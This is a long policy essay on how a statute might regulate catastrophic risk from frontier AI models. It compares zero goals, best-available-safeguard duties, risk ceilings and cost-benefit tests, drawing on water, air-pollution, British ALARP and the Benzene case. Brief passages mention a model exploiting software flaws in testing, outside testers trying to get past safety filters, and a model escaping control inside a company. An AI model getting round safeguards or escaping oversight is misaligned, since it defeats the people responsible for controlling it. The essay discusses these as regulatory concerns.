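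The duty also depends on cost forecasts, which tend to be too high. *Technology-Based?* (Colburn, 2017) cites a review by Winston Harrington and colleagues, who found that forecasts of regulatory costs were much more likely to be too high than too low, largely because forecasters ignored innovation. In an extreme case described by Shapiro and Glicksman, electric utilities predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost $10,000 a ton, but companies later made some of the cuts for as little as $100 a ton. An AI regulator that accepted forecasts like these would leave affordable safeguards off the list. Yearly reviews would help, because between reviews at least one developer might try an omitted safeguard and learn its real cost.

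### What a goal of zero adds

A statute could require developers to use the best available safeguards without stating any goal. Supporters of a zero goal want the statute to include one because it spares the legislature from choosing an acceptable number of deaths, and because each review would then aim to bring the risk closer to zero.

Any goal other than zero requires a figure for acceptable risk. A legislature might have to declare, for example, that a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster killing thousands of people is acceptable, and then defend that choice to voters. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the Clean Water Act, rejected that kind of calculation. In a passage that Shapiro and Glicksman quote, he asked, "Can we afford rivers and lakes and streams and life itself?" and he thought the answer was obvious.

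A law with a zero goal still tolerates some deaths, but only because nobody has found a feasible way to prevent them. Once somebody finds one, that justification no longer holds. If the legislature instead sets an acceptable level of risk, a regulator can stop once it reaches that level, even if a better safeguard becomes available the next year.

A zero goal can refer to the number of catastrophes or to their probability. As long as companies run powerful models, nobody can bring the probability to exactly zero or prove that it is zero. A country can meet a goal of no catastrophes year after year, but it can do so by luck. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, independent of other years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. The country has about a 95% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe, even though it is running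 a risk that many people would find intolerable.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence from the record alone. This is why the specimen clause uses both meanings, with a goal about catastrophes themselves and a duty about their probability. A regulator could not excuse a missing safeguard just because nothing had gone wrong yet.

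The same arithmetic supports aiming for a risk that keeps falling, as well as one that is low. If the yearly risk stays at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe grows to 63% over 1,000 years. If successive reviews halve the risk every five years, the total chance never goes much above 1%, however long people keep building frontier models. Reviews might not achieve this, and more capable models could push the risk up between them.

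A literal zero is also more attainable for AI than for drinking water. Companies could remove the risk from new frontier models by not building them, but a town cannot stop supplying water. Driesen makes the same point about factories. An industry can always meet a fully protective goal by shutting down, so requiring only what is feasible is a value judgement. He makes that judgement because losing a job seriously harms a worker, while a cost spread over many customers hardly hurts anyone. He would spend $10 million to prevent one death from cancer if that added $10 to the price of each of a million televisions, but he thinks a regulator could reasonably refuse if preventing the death put 10,000 people out of work.

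This justification is weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The feasibility limit in an AI law would have to rest mainly on the judgement that the models' benefits make them worth having. The legislature would make that judgement once, instead of an agency making it case by case. People who disagree with it have little reason to accept the limit.

### Whether an unreachable goal is empty or misleading

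A goal that nobody can enforce or expects to reach may seem to serve no purpose. The water law requires EPA to justify stopping short of the goal, but the justification can be as thin as the cost comparison for benzene, and zero goals have not led EPA to keep tightening most of the standards.

The zero goal therefore improves safeguards only if other parts of the law make the regulator act on it. The specimen clause includes a yearly review and a no-backsliding rule. A drafter could strengthen it by requiring the regulator to publish, at each review, which safeguards it rejected and why. Outside researchers could then challenge a claim that a safeguard was too expensive or did not work.

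The objection that a zero goal misleads people is harder to answer for AI than for water. When EPA calls water within the benzene limit safe, it can point to an estimate of the remaining cancer risk. An AI regulator could not honestly call a model safe just because its developer had used every listed safeguard. But people who hear that the national goal is no catastrophe and that the company complies with the law might still conclude that the model is safe. The statute could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to state plainly which serious risks remain for each generation of models, and by barring developers from advertising compliance as proof of safety.

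### The ARI blueprint

The closest known AI proposal to this design is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. It has no zero goal, but its standards would rise as safeguards improve.

The blueprint would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the danger, why those tests are sufficient, what result would trigger a response, and when it would notify the government. The regulator could add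 areas but not remove any of the five. The rules would apply both to models a developer releases and to those it uses only internally.

So far this resembles the state laws. The main difference is that the government would set minimum standards for the frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle, whose length ARI leaves open. The regulator would draw on developers' published commitments and research, technical analysis by CAISI, independent safety research and its own examiners' findings. It would then use its own judgment to set the standards, rather than averaging what companies already do or simply adopting the industry's best practice.

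According to ARI, feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". This means in part that a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can lead the government to require more of every developer at the next review. Similarly, EPA in 1987 could base a limit on technology that few utilities yet used.

A duty to use the best available safeguard could discourage invention, because a company that develops a better one may create a new obligation for itself. Critics of technology-based pollution rules have long made that objection. Wagner replies that such rules can also reward pioneers, which seems plausible if the pioneer can meet the new standard more cheaply than its rivals. Colburn concludes that decades of research have produced no general guidance on which kind of regulation best promotes innovation.

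Read literally, the phrase also lets the regulator set a standard that no developer can yet meet. Under the water law, EPA can require no more than the best affordable treatment can achieve, but ARI's blueprint has no test of affordability. Developers would have to state in their frameworks the conditions for stopping development or deployment, and ARI would have them halt during any dispute over whether a mitigation was adequate. The floor could therefore work as a limit on risk, though ARI does not say how much risk would be too much.

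The no-backsliding rule is close to the one for drinking water. Advances in safety research could allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement, but the public must never face lower safety margins than in the previous cycle. This sensibly allows a better safeguard to replace an old one. But someone must also compare safety margins across different safeguards and generations of models, which requires some of the risk estimates that a technology benchmark was meant to avoid. A simpler rule would forbid dropping a safeguard unless its replacement performed at least as well in the same tests.

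Two further provisions have no counterpart in the ordinary process for setting water limits. The government could immediately halt a dangerous activity, recall a model or order specific mitigations, but any such order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This expiry date is hard to reconcile with standards that are never supposed to weaken, because all the federal standards would disappear at once if Congress failed to act. While the system was in force, states could keep stricter laws, and complying with the federal standards would not protect a developer from liability under state law.

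A zero goal would be easy to add to the blueprint and would fill a gap in it. ARI wants standards to be "adequate" and to reflect the best practices that safety science supports, but its blueprint does not define adequacy in terms of any final aim. If the goal were no catastrophe, a regulator that left the minimum standards unchanged would have to explain why it could not get closer to that goal.

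Binding standards have support beyond ARI. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. They did not ask for a zero goal or the best available safeguards, so the letter is evidence of support for an enforceable minimum but not for this way of setting it.

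### The record of the Clean Water Act

Congress tried a similar combination for rivers and lakes. The Clean Water Act of 1972 set a national goal of ending the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985, with an interim goal of water clean enough for fishing and swimming by July 1983. Neither goal was enforceable against a polluter, but the act's limits on discharges were. For some industrial sources, EPA based those limits on the "best available technology economically achievable".

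The country missed the 1985 goal by a wide margin, and factories and sewage plants still discharge pollutants. In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, the economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro (2017) analysed 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites. They found that pollution nonetheless fell substantially after 1972, and that the share of waters safe for fishing had risen by 12 percentage points by 2001. More than half of the country's river and stream miles still violated pollution standards when they wrote, even though government and industry had spent over $1 trillion.

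This is fair evidence that a missed goal need not undermine a law, since the technology limits did not depend on the 1985 date and stayed in force after it passed. It is much weaker evidence that the goal or the technology limits caused the improvement. Keiser and Shapiro isolate the effect of a different part of the Act, the $650 billion spent through federal grants to municipal sewage plants. They find that the grants caused some of the decline in pollution, at a cost of about $1.5 million for each mile of river made fishable for a year. The grants raised house values by less than they cost.

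Opponents therefore cannot use the $1.5 million figure directly against technology standards, because it measures what subsidies to cities achieved. But most recent studies put the benefits of cleaning up rivers and lakes below the costs, according to a later review by Keiser and Shapiro, *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (2019). They warn that these studies may leave out important benefits. Keiser gave Iowa State University the example of people who value certain fish even though they will never see or catch them. The benefits of investments in drinking water compare more favorably with the costs. By the review's count, public and private spending on clean rivers, lakes and drinking water has come to nearly $5 trillion since EPA's founding, or about 0.8% of GDP in most years.

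In a brief for the Cato Institute, Keiser and Shapiro suggest that the benefits may be low because people can replace a dirty river more easily than dirty air or tap water, by going fishing somewhere else. This reason does not apply to AI, because nobody could avoid a large AI catastrophe so easily. Preventing one would be worth far more than a cleaner river, but whether a safeguard is worth its cost would still depend on how much it lowered the probability of catastrophe.

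Gaps in coverage also limited what the Act achieved. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that polluted runoff from farms has never faced meaningful controls. Even the strictest limits on factories could not bring total pollution near zero. An AI law would have the same weakness if dangerous models came from developers below its thresholds or outside the country. A goal covering all frontier models would at least make that gap visible at each review.

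Progress would also be harder to see. The Clean Water Act's successes and failures show up in millions of readings, and a partly cleaned river is still better than one left alone. If a law cut the yearly risk of AI catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the record would probably not show the improvement for decades, because even at 1 in 100, the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is about 60%.

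## The case for a risk ceiling that binds whatever is feasible

If the best available safeguards cut a model's risk of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, a developer that uses them could release the model and still comply with the specimen clause. Supporters of a risk ceiling would forbid any model whose residual risk exceeds a fixed level, even if nobody knows how to reduce that risk further.

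Drinking water law has the same gap, but it matters less there because EPA could check that the cancer risk left by its benzene limit was small, and because a town needs drinking water even if it is imperfect.

### Withholding a model

Supporters of a ceiling argue that "we did everything feasible" is a much weaker excuse for an AI company than for a water utility. A city has to keep supplying water while it looks for a better filter, because the alternative may be no tap water at all. An AI developer can hold back a dangerous new model until the safeguards improve, since nobody depends on it yet and people can usually keep using last year's model.

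In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help during testing. The company gave it only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, judging that its safeguards had become robust enough. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead.

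This shows that a leading developer can keep its best model off the market and use the time to build better safeguards. It is weaker evidence for a legal ceiling, because no rule forced the decision. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not even stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. The company also judged the model's catastrophic risk to be low, so a ceiling on that risk might well have allowed a general release.

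Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group of outsiders had also gained access. A risk ceiling that applied only to public release would not cover a model that escaped control inside the company or was stolen.

A developer can sometimes withdraw a model after releasing it. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers could still use the company's older models in the meantime.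 Withdrawal would be much harder if hospitals and power companies relied on a model that had no substitute, like a town with one well. Withdrawal is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone can keep a copy.

The specimen clause is also ambiguous about withholding models. Restricted access counts as a safeguard, and refusing to release a model is its most restrictive form. If the regulator could put "do not release" on its list, a duty to use the most effective affordable safeguard might forbid every new model that developers could afford to shelve. If it could not, developers could release a model however much risk remained. A drafter therefore has to say when developers must withhold a model. A risk ceiling would do this, as would a comparison of benefits with risks like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

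### Proposals for a ceiling

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) works out the idea in detail. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it might forbid a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A company that fixes the number in advance cannot decide what is acceptable after seeing its estimate. A threshold also leaves developers free to find their own ways of reducing risk, an advantage over a compulsory list of safeguards, which may go out of date.

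Koessler and colleagues nevertheless did not recommend a strict ceiling, because they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. Companies would then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If a model crossed a risk threshold, the developer might have to notify a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

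Governments and companies endorsed part of this at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Sixteen developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and 27 countries and the EU signed a related statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Companies then published safety frameworks, but these do little to define how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All scored below 25% on defining the risk the company would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so those companies could stay within their limits even if every company's models became more dangerous together.

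Later work has developed methods for setting a ceiling but has not settled how high it should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers and regulators a template but sets no red lines itself. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems in high-risk uses, starting with a public decision on the acceptable failure rate. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has made that decision.

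The licensing that supporters of the MONITOR Act want would work as a ceiling if the regulator refused a model that already had every available safeguard. Without a stated level of risk, though, a developer cannot know what will pass, and a new administration could approve a model that the previous one would have refused.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, is more restrictive. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey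 Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Another signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and merely requires adequate safety measures.

Russell's description fits the first condition, which sets a ceiling by scientific agreement instead of a number. It fits the second less well, because a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it. The Statement also applies to development, so it would cover a model that never left the company's computers.

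### Two laws with a ceiling above a feasibility duty

#### Toxic air pollutants in the United States

From 1970, the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit toxic emissions to protect health with an "ample margin of safety". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, that seemed to require zero emissions, which could mean closing an industry. The agency "essentially froze up", according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, and by 1990 it had issued fewer than ten standards. A legislature that made the zero goal for AI enforceable could expect similar trouble.

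A federal court told EPA in 1987 to separate the question of acceptable risk from the question of cost. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes the procedure it adopted for benzene emissions, in which the agency first decides how much risk is acceptable, considering only health. It presumes that someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years should have an estimated cancer risk no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

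EPA then sets the enforceable standard, which may be stricter than the acceptable level but not looser. At this stage it may consider cost and feasibility, and it tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of 1 in a million or less. For benzene storage tanks, it estimated the most exposed person's risk at 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 and required controls to lower it to 3 in 100,000. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the risk was already 2 in 100,000, and EPA did not require further controls because they would have reduced emissions by less than 1%.

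In 1990 Congress required EPA to set technology standards before applying this procedure. EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* explains that existing plants must limit emissions at least as well as the average of the top-performing 12% of similar plants, and that EPA bases the standard for new plants on the best similar plant. Within eight years, the agency reviews the remaining risk and must tighten the standard if people still lack an ample margin of safety. EPA can therefore reduce emissions before determining how dangerous they are, and address any remaining danger later.

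The ceiling is flexible in practice. EPA wrote in 1989 that 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, was not a "rigid line", and it later accepted twice that risk from coke ovens. The Federal Register's *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (2005) lists the factors EPA considered, including that fewer than 10 people faced a risk above 100 in a million and that the expected toll was one cancer every 25 years.

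It is also unclear whether EPA can review the residual risk more than once. EPA must review technology at least every eight years, but the Act requires only one review of risk, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026). In 2024, EPA completed a second risk review for plants that sterilise products with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. In March 2026, it proposed to reverse its position, arguing that the Act allows only the review it had completed in 2006.

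An AI law would have to require a new risk review for each generation of models before its release. EPA can discover after eight years that a standard for a slow poison is too weak and still prevent most of the harm by tightening it, but a review that followed an AI catastrophe would come too late.

#### The British rule

In Britain, the ceiling and the duty apply together. Under a framework that grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They may stop when the cost of a further measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. In the nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, the regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. ALARP mainly applies between those two levels.

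This duty is less strict than the best-available-safeguard duty but stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 1 in a million, the safeguard from the earlier example, which would halve that risk, is worth $5 million. If it cost $7 million, a cost-benefit test would let the developer refuse it, but ALARP would probably require it. If it cost $50 million, ten times the benefit, the developer could probably refuse it under ALARP too. The best-available-safeguard duty would require it at either price.

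The British ceiling is much looser than EPA's. Both are set at 1 in 10,000, but the British figure is a yearly risk and EPA's is a lifetime risk. Over 70 years, the British ceiling adds up to about 7 in 1,000, some 70 times EPA's presumptive limit. Even the risk that British regulators consider broadly acceptable, 1 in a million a year, adds up to about 7 in 100,000, which is close to that limit. The comparison is rough, because EPA's figure is for cancers and the British figures are for deaths.

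Neither country's figures would transfer directly to AI, because they limit the risk to one person. If a million people each face a separate 1 in 10,000 risk of death, about 100 of them will die. If they all face a single catastrophe instead, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is the same, but many people would consider the second situation worse, and regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry, so a legislature could find a precedent for almost any number in that range.

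Extinction raises a further problem for ALARP. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying established safety engineering to frontier AI, observes that an existential catastrophe appears to be infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate any assessment. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty because a developer may stop reducing risk once the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That is true only if the developer puts a finite value on human survival. If the loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, and the developer could never justify releasing the model.

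### Whether anyone could show compliance

The main objection to a numerical ceiling is that nobody can show a model meets it. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records of many flights. Developers have little such data about AI catastrophes, so their estimates rest on risk models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against relying on risk thresholds, and add that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a developer puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and a critic puts it at 1 in 50, no available test can show who is right. A legal ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would then allow or ban the model depending on whose estimate the law accepted.

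A US regulator could lose such a dispute, as OSHA did in the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision. In 1978, OSHA had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that because benzene causes cancer and nobody had found a safe dose, the limit should be the lowest feasible one. The reasoning behind a zero goal with a feasible limit is very similar.

The Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, concluded that OSHA first had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it, which OSHA had not done. OSHA did not issue a new limit of 1 part per million until 1987, after it had produced the risk estimates. In the meantime, workers could legally be exposed to the higher level.

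Stevens did not demand precise figures from OSHA. He thought a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from petrol fumes significant. He also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the requirement to show a significant risk would leave workers unprotected when science could not yet measure a danger, as it cannot yet for frontier AI.

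The decision interpreted a workplace safety statute, so it does not automatically apply to a new AI law, but drafters of either design should treat it as a warning. A best-available-safeguard duty should state that the regulator need not find a significant risk before listing a safeguard, or a court might read that condition into it. A ceiling is more vulnerable to this kind of ruling because, by definition, it depends on a finding about risk. If the regulator had to prove that a model exceeded the ceiling, the models that scientists understood least would be the hardest to stop.

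### Capability limits and the burden of proof

Supporters' simplest reply is that a rough estimate is sometimes enough. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and the developer's own optimistic estimate is 1 in 500, nobody needs a more precise figure to decide that the model should be held back. This works only when all credible estimates fall on the same side of the ceiling.

Another reply is to state the ceiling in terms of what a model can do. The regulator would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out how a model could cause that much harm, and identify the abilities it would need. Testers would then look for those abilities, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, recommends breaking each dangerous ability into the simpler skills that a model must acquire first, and using those skills as earlier warning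 thresholds.

Under most existing capability thresholds, a developer can still go ahead with a model that crosses the threshold if the safeguards are adequate. Such a threshold becomes a ceiling only if the developer must stop when the safeguards fall short, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies leave that decision to their own discretion. Capabilities can also be a poor guide to risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that capability criteria are poorly suited to dangers that a model's performance doesn't reveal. The danger from a given ability depends too on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

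The Mythos Preview tests show how uncertain a capability finding can be. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed this threshold, and applied strong safeguards anyway. A higher threshold concerns significant help with new weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold as intended, and said it would probably revise the wording. A statutory ceiling would need tighter definitions and someone other than the developer to interpret them.

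The third reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. In the Benzene case, the limit failed because OSHA had to prove the risk and the evidence was too uncertain. If a developer had to prove safety, the same uncertainty would keep its model off the market. British law already does something similar in section 40 of the 1974 Act, which requires an employer charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An AI developer could submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough in a particular use.

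Shifting the burden does not produce the missing evidence, so much depends on how convincing the safety case has to be. If the regulator demanded proof that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000, probably no frontier model could pass. If it accepted any plausible argument, the ceiling would stop very little. A drafter could avoid both outcomes by requiring the developer to pass a defined test. The following addition to the specimen clause is again only an illustration:

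> (e) The Agency shall publish a list of critical capabilities. No developer shall release a model with a listed capability until independent testers, given the time and resources the Agency specifies, have failed to get past its safeguards and use that capability. The cost of compliance is not a defence.

This rule would bind a developer that had already installed every available safeguard, without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The result would depend heavily on how much time the testers had. Before the release of Fable 5, an outside testing programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around its safeguards, but Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks such methods are probably impossible to prevent completely, so a rule that allowed unlimited testing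 could become a ban.

The test is also better suited to misuse than to loss of control. Testers can try to trick a filter into releasing dangerous information, but they cannot so easily rule out harmful behaviour that a model has never shown. To set a firm ceiling on the risk of losing control, a legislature would have to restrict models by their general capability, as the Statement on Superintelligence proposes, or accept a judgement about risk that no test can confirm.

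## The case for weighing costs, or for disclosure and liability

A duty to use the best available safeguards depends on what developers can afford, and a risk ceiling depends on how much risk remains. Neither rule requires anyone to show that a safeguard prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Many economists think that comparison should determine which safeguards the law requires. Other critics doubt that a legislature or an agency can choose safeguards for AI at all, and would leave the choice to developers, private certifiers and the courts.

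### What developers can afford and what safety is worth

The law professors Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, conclude that feasibility standards lead to both too much regulation and too little, and should have no place in government. These standards base the required safeguards on what companies can afford, and that amount may be much larger or smaller than the harm the safeguards prevent.

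Two invented safeguards illustrate the two errors. The first costs frontier developers $200 million a year and averts $20 million in expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). Developers can easily afford it, so a duty to use the best available safeguards would require it, and society would spend $180 million a year more than it gets back. Some of that money might have paid for safety work that prevented more harm.

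The second safeguard would avert $50 billion in expected harm a year but costs $15 billion, which would put the developers out of business, so the duty doesn't require it. The developers keep operating without it, and the public remains exposed to a risk that would have been well worth removing.

A cost-benefit test reverses both results. It rejects the first safeguard and requires the second, even if developers then shut down, as long as the models' expected harm exceeds their benefit. If the models were worth $100 billion a year to their users, the government would do better to help pay for the safeguard than to lose the models or run the risk. Posner and another co-author, Matthew Adler, wrote that "a sufficiently harmful industry should be bankrupted". Supporters of a risk ceiling would agree, but without first weighing the industry's benefits.

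In *Reforming Environmental Law*, Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made an earlier economic case against rules based on the best available technology. They complain that such rules "soak the rich" by setting tougher limits for a profitable industry simply because it can pay for them. An agency may also regulate "to the hilt" whatever reaches its agenda first, leaving too little capacity for more serious dangers that scientists discover later. They cite 12 studies of air pollution control. In seven, conventional regulation cost more than four times as much as the cheapest way to reach the same result, and in four it cost about 75% more.

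Much of that waste came from imposing the same controls on plants with very different costs, a problem that matters less in an industry with only a handful of developers. Ackerman and Stewart proposed market incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These work for sulphur dioxide, which can be measured in tons, but regulators can't issue permits for catastrophic risk without first measuring it.

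The twelfth study, of sulphate pollution in Los Angeles, may be the most relevant to AI. It found an extra cost of only 7%, partly because the city's air needed so much cleaning that every source had to do nearly everything it could afford. If the danger from AI is large enough to justify almost every available safeguard, a feasibility duty and a cost-benefit test will require much the same safeguards. The two differ most when the danger is small or when even the best affordable safeguards would leave much of it in place.

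### Driesen's reply

Driesen, replying to Masur and Posner, objects that they assume what they set out to prove. They define overregulation mainly as regulation whose costs exceed its benefits, so any standard other than cost-benefit analysis is bound to fail. Driesen thinks it also matters who bears the costs, which was the point of the television example.

*Equity and Feasibility Regulation* (Waisman 2016) develops this into an argument about fairness, using OSHA's chromium rule. On plausible assumptions, cost-benefit analysis would have favoured a limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre over the 5 that OSHA chose. The stricter limit cut a worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. By OSHA's valuation of life, that reduction was worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The extra cost totalled $112 million, but was probably much less than $100 for each consumer.

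The fairness argument fits AI less well because an AI catastrophe could kill almost anyone, including the models' users and the developers' shareholders, whereas chromium workers take a risk so that other people can have cheaper goods. It is strongest for people who would share the danger but get little from the models, such as those in countries where few people can afford them.

Neither scholar fully answers the problem of the second safeguard. Driesen concedes that a feasibility standard may underregulate extremely harmful substances, but replies that Congress can pass stricter rules for particular ones. Waisman thinks stopping at the feasible level makes sense only if the industry is still beneficial overall at that point, and people disagree about whether frontier AI would be.

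Driesen is more persuasive about the weaknesses of cost-benefit analysis in practice. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned EPA's phase-out of asbestos. Across the whole industry, the rule would have cost about $2 million to $4 million for each life saved, which most supporters of cost-benefit analysis would accept. But the court looked separately at asbestos pipe, for which the figure was $43 million to $76 million. Whether the cost looked acceptable depended on how broadly the industry was defined, the same flaw that Masur and Posner found in feasibility analysis.

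The value analysts put on a life is just as flexible. Economists often infer it from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. According to Driesen, analysts could justify $2.6 million per life using studies of non-unionised workers, or $42.3 million using studies of unionised women. A $200 million safeguard expected to save 10 lives would fail a cost-benefit test at the lower value, which makes its benefit $26 million, and pass at the higher one, which makes it $423 million.

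### When nobody knows the expected harm

The two invented safeguards come with figures for expected harm, which a regulator would not have. Since 1981, the White House has reviewed significant US regulations by weighing their costs and benefits. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), this method has a major blind spot in how it handles harms whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence.

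Rare catastrophes are especially hard to weigh because the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected loss. In the two invented cases below, the chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, but the probability of larger disasters falls at different rates.

| Damage | Chance, falling slowly | Expected harm | Chance, falling fast | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
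| $100 billion | 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 25,000 | $40 million | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 125,000 | $80 million | 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 |

When the chance falls fast, an analyst can ignore everything above $100 billion and get about the right total. When it falls slowly, each larger disaster adds more than the one before. The total is then $70 million if the analyst stops at $1 trillion and $150 million if the last row is included. A $100 million safeguard that removed all the risk would cost more than the loss it prevents under the first total, but less under the second.

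The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) analyses a more extreme version of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He considers harms with a "fat tail", meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse. Too few extreme events have occurred to show how thin the tail is. In Weitzman's model, protection against disaster then has unlimited value until the analyst puts a figure on the survival of civilisation, and the result depends heavily on that figure. A cost-benefit study of AI could therefore look precise and still rest mainly on the analyst's assumption about the worst case. The economist William Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's theorem holds only under certain conditions, which include strong risk aversion as well as fat tails. It therefore doesn't prove that every conceivable catastrophe justifies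 unlimited spending.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't always require a precise probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) describes breakeven analysis, in which a regulator works out how large the benefit must be to justify the cost. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits are likely to fall.

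A $200 million safeguard against a $10 trillion catastrophe breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 50,000. If credible estimates of the reduction run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the safeguard is worth buying whichever is right. If they run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, breakeven analysis cannot show whether it is worth buying. Sunstein accepts that the method fails when both the costs and the benefits could be anywhere from nothing to enormous, and people's views of AI often range that widely.

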